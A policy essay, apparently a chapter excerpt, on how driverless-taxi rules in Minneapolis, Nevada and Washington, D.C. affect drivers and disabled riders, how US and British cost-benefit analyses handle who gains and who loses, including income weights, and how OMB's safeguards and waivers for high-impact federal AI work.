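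Whether safer travel will miss the poor, as predicted, now depends on where driverless taxis run as well as what they cost. *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas* (Zoltek, 2026) reports that the service opened on September 14, 2026 with a service area of 24 square miles. That left out most of the urban area, which covers more than 400 square miles, though companies have good reason to start small.

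### The Minneapolis monitor

Waymo began testing in the Minneapolis area in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a person behind the wheel. Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars, and officials disagree about whether they are legal without one. In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed that every driverless taxi carry a licensed human monitor with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The company would have to pay the monitor at least the city's minimum wage, which is $16.37 an hour this year. Payroll taxes and breaks would probably bring the full cost to about $20 an hour. Rogelberg reports that no other American city had proposed such a rule.

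The sponsors' reasons were safety and jobs. Council member Robin Wonsley based the safety argument on Waymo cars in other cities that had caused traffic jams, blocked first responders and passed stopped school buses. A person in the driver's seat could fix most of these problems in seconds. Minneapolis also has hard winters, and Waymo was still testing how its cars handle them. At a public hearing on September 22, a Tesla owner said that her car had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch during construction season (MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026)). But her Tesla relies on an attentive driver, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how a Waymo would drive.

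A monitor is a limited safeguard because people find it very hard to keep watching a machine that almost never makes a mistake. The safety driver in the Uber test car involved in the fatal Arizona crash was streaming a television show on her phone. Monitors are useful when a car is new to a place and still makes frequent errors, which is why Waymo uses them in tests. They become less useful as the car improves, but under the ordinance the expense would stay the same.

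A rule that ended after a winter of good results would have met much of the safety concern for far less money. Wonsley said the council could adjust the ordinance before it took effect in October 2027, but as written it would have forced a company to pay for both a human driver and the technology meant to replace one. Such a taxi costs more to run than an ordinary Uber, so hardly anyone would have a reason to offer it. The ordinance would also have ruled out cars without a steering wheel, such as those Zoox runs in Las Vegas.

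Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban" (MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026)). The company has an obvious interest in opposing it, but the arithmetic supports this description. Mayor Jacob Frey's office called the ordinance "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to overrule the city (MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026)).

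The council passed the ordinance on October 1, and Frey explained his veto on television the next day (Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On October 15 the council voted 7–5 to override him, two votes short of the nine it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Wonsley promised to try again. Neighboring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026)). Minneapolis was left with no rule of its own, not even a low-cost one such as a duty to report blocked ambulances.

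### What drivers would lose

The jobs argument for the ordinance is stronger than the safety argument. A drivers' association quoted in MinnPost (2023) says Minneapolis has thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers, most of them people of color. One man who drives for both companies, Said Mohamed, told MPR News that "so many drivers have invested their entire life in this industry." Council member Jamal Osman pointed out that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while Waymo's revenue goes to Silicon Valley.

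Uber and Lyft drivers in Minneapolis fought for years for the pay they have now. In 2023 the city council voted to guarantee them at least $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute, but Mayor Frey vetoed that ordinance too. Star Tribune's *Minneapolis mayor vetoes rideshare benefits but announces pay boost for Uber drivers* reports that one of his objections was that higher fares would price out people who are poor, older or use wheelchairs. He instead got Uber to promise its drivers the city's minimum wage and at least $5 a trip, but the promise did not cover Lyft drivers (Fortune (2023)). The state later set lower minimums of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute, and both companies stayed.

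At the state rates, a driver earns at least $11.05 for a five-mile trip that takes 15 minutes. If the driver also spends ten minutes reaching the passenger, and the car costs $3.30 to run for the whole journey, the driver makes about $18.50 an hour after those costs. A monitor's job at the minimum wage would pay about $2 an hour less. But few such jobs would exist if the rule kept the companies away, so drivers would mainly benefit by keeping the work they have.

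The losses would probably begin well before anyone had to quit. A driver who is still paying off a car would get fewer trips and wait longer between them. Nationally, this may happen slowly. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs projection that robotaxis will have about 8% of the US ride-hailing market by 2030, up from less than 1% in 2025. It could happen much faster in a city where a company deploys hundreds of cars in a year.

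Drivers and poor passengers therefore want opposite things. The choice of rule should depend on how many people are on each side and how much each would lose, not only on whether it favors the poor. A passenger who saves $3 on an occasional ride gains much less than a driver loses when his income falls by a third, but a passenger who can finally get to work may gain as much as the driver loses.

### Refusals of guide dogs

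Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the Minneapolis hearing that drivers sometimes suddenly cancel his rides and that he wonders whether his disability is the reason. Other blind residents, especially those with service animals, had told him they struggle to get rides. He said that poor transportation keeps disabled people out of jobs and that he might choose a driverless car if he could.

American disability law already forbids these refusals. The Department of Justice sued Uber in September 2025, alleging that its drivers routinely refuse people with service animals or folding wheelchairs, and asked for $125 million for riders who had complained. Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the relevant part of the law does not cover the company (Department of Justice, *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*). In November 2026 the department sued Lyft, alleging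 similar refusals (Moon (2026), *DOJ lawsuit says Lyft routinely refuses service to passengers with disabilities*).

These are allegations, but an arbitrator ruled on an earlier case in 2021, ordering Uber to pay $1.1 million to Lisa Irving, a blind woman in the San Francisco area whom drivers had refused or harassed 14 times. She said the missed rides made her late for work and contributed to her losing her job. Most riders will never bring such a case. A driver who sees a passenger with a dog can cancel and blame the traffic, and the passenger can't easily prove otherwise.

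The National Federation of the Blind, an organization of blind Americans, supports driverless cars in large part because they have no driver who could object to a guide dog. It wants laws that let blind people ride without a licensed or sighted companion, and it wants companies to make their apps and controls usable without sight. A rule like the one in Minneapolis would conflict only partly with the first request, because the company would supply the licensed person. A paid monitor would also have less reason to refuse a dog than a driver who has to clean the hair out of his own car. The greater danger for blind riders is that the rule would leave them with no driverless service.

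The second request is for a stricter standard. A blind passenger may need the car to make a sound and stop at the right door, whereas a sighted one can spot it across the street and walk over. A poor drop-off can leave a blind passenger on the wrong side of a busy road with no driver to ask for help. The cost of making the app work with a screen reader is mostly fixed, and small compared with the cost of developing a driverless car.

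Nobody appears to have measured how many more trips blind people take, or how many find work, once driverless taxis arrive. Price will limit the benefit, because two rides a day at Waymo's average San Francisco fare would cost nearly $10,000 over 250 working days. A blind person on a low income may be able to rely on the taxis to get to a job interview or a hospital appointment, but not afford them for a daily commute.

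### Wheelchair users and the Nevada complaint

Driverless cars are much less help to people who have to stay in their wheelchairs during the ride. These passengers need a vehicle with a ramp or lift, enough headroom and a way to secure the chair. In an ordinary accessible van, the driver straps the chair in. A driverless taxi company needs an automatic system to do this, or has to send an attendant.

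The usual alternative is paratransit, the van service that American transit agencies must provide for disabled people near their bus routes. Passengers generally have to book it a day ahead. The law has done little to make taxis a better option, because it does not require companies to buy wheelchair-accessible cars. If driverless taxis replaced human-driven ones and were no more accessible, wheelchair users could end up worse off, because the few accessible vans might lose their other passengers and stop operating.

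In August 2026, Nevada's transportation regulator allowed Uber, Tesla and Waymo to charge for driverless rides (Moon, 2026, *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*). A wheelchair user petitioned against Waymo's permit, arguing that the service broke the state's accessibility law (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*). Under Nevada's rules, a company that cannot provide an accessible vehicle must direct the passenger to another provider that can, "if available". The regulator told News From The States that companies must deal with this before they get a final permit, but would not elaborate. Waymo said it would comply and was considering going further, but did not describe its plan.

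The petitioner's complaint has merit even if Waymo technically complies with the rule. A company can satisfy the "if available" wording by giving out a phone number, but a person who calls it may wait two hours or get no ride. A stronger rule would require the company to arrange the trip itself, with a similar wait and the same fare.

Requiring accessible driverless cars would be stricter still, and there are no good public figures for what it would cost. Suppose an accessible car costs $30,000 more than a standard one and a fifth of the fleet must be accessible. With the lifetime and share of empty miles in the earlier example, that adds 4 cents to each paid mile across the whole fleet. Designing the car might cost another $30 million, which would add 5 cents per paid mile for a company with 4,000 cars and $1 for a company with 200.

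For a company of Waymo's size, the rule might raise the price of a five-mile ride by about 45 cents. All passengers would pay a little more so that a group with very poor alternatives could use the service, which seems a reasonable trade. A small competitor might not survive the rule unless it could buy a finished design.

Deciding when to require wheelchair-accessible driverless taxis is harder. If a city allowed no driverless taxis until the accessible ones were ready, blind people would have to wait too, even though they don't need those vehicles. Without a deadline, companies could put off the work indefinitely, and wheelchair users would lose their best chance to influence the design.

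### The bill that failed in Washington, D.C.

Washington considered a more careful compromise. In May 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, introduced a bill to allow driverless taxis, and he revised it in November after a ten-hour hearing. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Greg Rogers, 2026) describes the new version. Companies would have to start adding wheelchair-accessible cars by January 2032, or 18 months after the city certified that one was in commercial service elsewhere in the country, whichever came first. A fifth of each fleet would have to be accessible by 2034. Blind passengers could ride before the wheelchair-accessible cars arrived. A company might, however, delay introducing an accessible car in other cities to avoid triggering the earlier deadline.

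The bill also required companies to spread their cars across all eight wards according to demand, so that people in poorer districts would not wait much longer for a ride. Remote workers would oversee the cars, and the city could set how many cars each worker handled.

The bill offered drivers the right to bargain collectively, a limit of 800 driverless cars in the city and some money for retraining. The retraining fund would have been small. If 800 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fee of 7.5 cents a mile would raise $3 million, and permits at $750 a car would add $600,000. For the first three years, a quarter of what remained after the city's expenses would go to retraining, or at most $900,000 in the first year. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year, those cars could replace up to 1,000 drivers, and the first year's money would then come to at most $900 for each.

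A higher fee could do much more for drivers and still cost passengers less than a monitor. To give each of those 1,000 drivers $10,000 a year, the city would need an extra 25 cents for each mile driven. That is about 42 cents per paid mile, a quarter of the $1.67 that a monitor in every car would cost. The payment would not replace a full income, and drivers have reason to doubt that a council would keep paying it. But it would help them without taking the cars away from people who need them.

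The bill still lost political support. Janeese Lewis George, a council member who is expected to be the next mayor, called it "irresponsible" to rush the legalization of driverless cars when AI threatens so many jobs (Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*). Allen's committee voted the bill down on November 12 (Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

Rogers had estimated that paid rides were unlikely to begin before 2028 even if the council passed the bill this year. A new council takes over in January and will have to start again, so 2029 now looks more realistic. Drivers will keep their passengers in the meantime, but they did not get the right to bargain with Uber and Lyft. The bill would also have required the city to eliminate the longer waits that wheelchair users face for every kind of taxi, including those with human drivers.

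## How official cost-benefit rules count who gains and who loses

A city council can weigh the interests of taxi drivers and blind passengers however it likes, but a US federal agency that writes a major rule has to estimate the rule's costs and benefits. The agency is also supposed to describe who bears the costs and who receives the benefits. Agencies mostly produce the estimates but omit this description.

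### What agencies must do, and what they do

An executive order that President Clinton issued in 1993 requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of important rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the analyses. "Economically significant" rules, mainly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, need the fullest analysis, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). Under the order, agencies should maximize net benefits and consider "distributive impacts" and "equity", among other things. Under OMB's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, agencies should also describe the effects on different groups separately from the total costs and benefits.

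These requirements apply to rules, not to decisions about single products, so the FDA does not have to produce this kind of analysis when it rejects a drug or takes another year to review a device.

Cecot and Hahn (2022), in *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation*, examined 187 cost-benefit analyses from October 2003 to January 2021. They chose relatively complete ones that put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits. Even so, only 20% estimated any benefits for a particular group, and 19% estimated any costs. Only two gave the net effect on a demographic group, one for an Interior Department rule that affected oil and gas production on tribal lands and one for the rule's repeal.

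Agencies tended to estimate benefits for groups of people, such as children or low-income households, but costs for small businesses. A reader could therefore learn that a rule would help poor families, but not how much they would pay for it.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, estimated benefits by group in one of its 25 analyses. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, did so in two of 34. The Department of Energy did so in three-quarters of its 32, because it interprets the law on appliance standards as requiring it to consider groups such as low-income consumers. A legal duty seems to work better than a presidential request. *Regulation and Distribution* (Revesz 2020) argues that presidents' orders on distribution have languished because nobody in the executive branch enforces them the way OIRA enforces cost-benefit analysis.

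Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser found in *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses* that agencies often note only that a rule will not harm the health of children, minorities or people on low incomes. These statements leave out what these groups pay, and what they lose if a company stops selling a product because of the rule.

Britain and the European Union do no better than the United States at assessing who gains and who loses. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examined 907 analyses from 2016 to 2020. Only 9% of the American analyses, 6% of the British and 7% of the European Union's discussed effects on demographic groups at all. Three of the 907 estimated a group's net benefit.

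### Making a poorer person's dollar count for more

Suppose an agency does estimate the gains and losses of each group. It can then multiply them by a distributional weight before adding them up. The usual formula is

w = (M/Y)^ε

where

- M is the median income of the whole country,
- Y is the median income of the group,
- ε is how quickly the value of an additional dollar falls as income rises.

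If ε is 0, every dollar counts the same. If ε is 1, losing 1% of income counts the same for everybody. OMB chose 1.4 in 2023, which gives a weight of 2.6 (2^1.4) to a group with half the median income and 0.38 to a group with twice the median.

A hypothetical rule might require a professional to check every document drafted by AI legal software. It would cost poorer users $10 million a year, because they would pay more or go without, and save richer users $15 million by preventing expensive mistakes. Without weights, the rule has a net benefit of $5 million. In the table, the richer users are assumed to earn the median income, so their weight is 1.

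| Poorer group's income | Weight | Weighted cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the median | 1.0 | $10.0 million | +$5.0 million |
| 75% of the median | 1.5 | $15.0 million | About zero |
| 50% of the median | 2.6 | $26.4 million | −$11.4 million |

The weights change the result when the poorer group earns less than about 75% as much as the richer group. Only the ratio between the two incomes matters, because the national median cancels out. Weights can also favor stricter rules. If the rule instead cost the richer group $15 million and saved the poorer group $10 million, it would fail without weights but pass with them if the income gap were wide enough.

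The result also depends on how the agency converts effects into dollars. Cecot and Hahn describe a 2022 study by Daniel Hemel of NHTSA's 2014 rule requiring rearview cameras in new vehicles. US agencies usually value a life saved at the same amount for everyone, and on that basis the rule benefited lower-income people. But poorer people would pay less for the same small reduction in risk because they have more urgent uses for the money. When Hemel adjusted for this, the rule left lower-income people worse off, even though it was expected to save more lives among them.

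### Two years of change in Washington

The 2003 Circular did not mention weights. OMB's November 2023 revision allowed agencies to use them for the first time. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to ordinary final rules from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023).

*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order that President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, directed OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text. By then, the new guidance had applied to ordinary final rules for a month.

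Agencies have therefore gone back to describing distributional effects separately, without official weights. Under the 2025 order, they must also identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. That makes it important to count what the people protected by a rule would lose if it were repealed. The law professor Dan Farber complains that agencies now overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back (Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*).

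Britain still uses income weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.3, so a group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5. Officials first adjust incomes for household size and makeup. They must show the weighted result beside the unweighted one, so ministers can see how much difference the weights make.

When OMB defended its 2023 revision, it said Britain had used weighted analysis "for two decades". But Cecot and colleagues found weights in only 5 of 489 British analyses, mainly for policies that moved income between richer and poorer people, so Britain has very little experience of using weights to set a safety standard.

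### Arguments against weights

Many economists think governments should redistribute through taxes and choose rules by their total net benefit. In the legal software example, the government could adopt the rule, tax the richer users $12 million and give the money to the poorer ones. The poorer group would end up $2 million better off and the richer group $3 million better off. Neither group would get these gains if an agency rejected the rule because of the weights.

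In practice, the people who lose from a rule are rarely compensated. The agency that writes the rule usually has no power to tax anyone, and Congress is unlikely to pass a tax change for each rule. Even a willing government would struggle to find the people who would have used a product that never reached the market. In Washington, D.C., the losers from driverless taxis were easy to identify, but the failed bill offered them very little money for retraining. Cecot and Hahn report that rising inequality and Congress's inaction on redistribution have led some scholars to reconsider the tax argument. Revesz proposes making a permanent body of officials from several agencies responsible for helping groups that a rule seriously harms.

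Weights also give officials another number they can adjust to get the answer they want. If the poorer group in the example earns 70% of the median, the rule passes with an exponent of 1 and fails with 1.4. Both exponents are defensible, since HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.5. It uses 1.0 for comparing present and future benefits, while the main Green Book uses 1.3 for comparing rich and poor. Viscusi (2024), in *Why OMB's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects to OMB choosing the exponent on the public's behalf.

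With an exponent of 1.4, a group that earns a tenth of the median income gets a weight of 25, so a rough guess about its losses could decide the whole analysis. Equitable Growth (2025), a think tank that supports weights, still considers them feasible for many federal agencies. The Mercatus Center, a research group skeptical of regulation, would rather have analysts report who gains and who loses and leave the trade-off to elected officials. The British practice of showing both weighted and unweighted totals meets much of this objection, if the agency fixes the exponent before it sees the results.

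For many underserved groups, the more serious problem is that the weights use only income. A blind lawyer who earns the median income gets a weight of 1, the same as a sighted colleague on the same pay who can drive to work. So do median-income parents whose baby needs a heart catheter that no company will recertify. Adjusting for household size does not help, because it ignores the extra costs of living with a disability. British public bodies have a separate legal duty to consider equality for people with characteristics such as disability, but that duty does not quantify their losses.

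An agency could do more for these people by measuring their losses accurately. In the gain formula, b is the benefit of the product over what the person would otherwise have, so a poor alternative raises b whatever the person's income. If an agency assumes that everyone can fall back on the average alternative, it will underestimate b for people whose alternative is worse, and a weight will only multiply the wrong figure.

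### Can the cost of a safety rule kill people?

Some economists argue that agencies should also count the deaths a rule may cause by reducing people's incomes. People who pay higher prices or lose work have less to spend on medicine, good food and safer housing. If a rule makes enough people slightly poorer, some of them may die earlier. Income and survival are strongly linked. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that American men in the richest 1% could expect to live almost 15 years longer than men in the poorest 1%.

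OMB used this argument in 1992 against a proposed limit on air contaminants in construction, farming and maritime work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration expected the limit to save 8 to 13 lives a year at a cost of $163 million. OMB relied on an estimate, drawn from work by Ralph Keeney, that every $7.5 million of cost leads to one death. By that arithmetic, the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year, more than it would prevent.

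Later estimates implied far fewer deaths. In 1999 Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi put the figure at about $15 million per death, and in 2021 James Broughel and Viscusi put it at about $109 million. After a rough adjustment for inflation, the 1999 estimate implies that the same rule would cause about 12 deaths, roughly as many as it would prevent. The 2021 estimate implies about 3 deaths, so the rule would save several lives a year on balance.

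The early figures came from comparing the death rates of richer and poorer people. This exaggerates the effect of money, because illness also makes people poor, and education affects both income and health. The 2021 estimate instead starts from what people spend to reduce their risk of death. If they spend roughly a tenth of each additional dollar this way, and about $11 million of such spending saves one life, then losing about $110 million leads to one death.

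Critics also argue that compliance spending becomes wages for translators, engineers and taxi monitors. Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that American death rates tended to fall when unemployment rose, so a temporary loss of income does not reliably increase deaths. If an analysis already includes the full dollar cost, adding deaths attributed to lost income counts part of the same loss twice.

The argument is most convincing when the cost falls on people who already skip meals or medicine, because a national average understates the danger to them. Even so, at the 2021 figure, the $10 million cost in the legal software example would imply only about one death every 11 years. Patients who went without a beta blocker and children who went without a rotavirus vaccine faced a far more direct danger. An agency can use the missing product's effects to estimate those deaths, without a theory about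 income.

### Safeguards for the government's own AI

Federal agencies also use AI themselves, and here the rules explicitly allow for a safeguard that does more harm than good. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo of April 3, 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It does not regulate private companies' products. An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

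- test it before use,
- assess its likely impact,
- monitor it for harm,
- train the people who operate it,
- provide suitable human oversight,
- offer people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal,
- collect feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment has to compare the AI with the agency's existing process and cover the effects of both using it and not using it. The hospital translation rule largely left out the actual alternative to AI.

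An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a specific system if applying it "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt from the safeguards under certain conditions, including letting people opt out where possible.

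Suppose an emergency agency translates flood warnings by machine, and having a person check them takes six hours. The officer could waive the check, since a late warning may be worse than an awkwardly translated one. But the word "overall" doesn't specify whose risk counts. If the software is reliable in Spanish but poor in Somali, waiving the check for every language could lower the total risk and still misdirect Somali speakers. Waiving it only for Spanish would avoid this.

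Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Several other departments had published no update. Waivers were very rare. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document search tool from independent review, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

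Agencies can avoid the safeguards more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact. That decision removes all seven safeguards, whereas a waiver removes only the ones it names. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally falls outside the high-impact category if an official independently reviews its work (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without formally making the decision. An applicant whom the software wrongly ranks last may never learn that it played a part, and without the safeguards the agency does not have to test for such errors.
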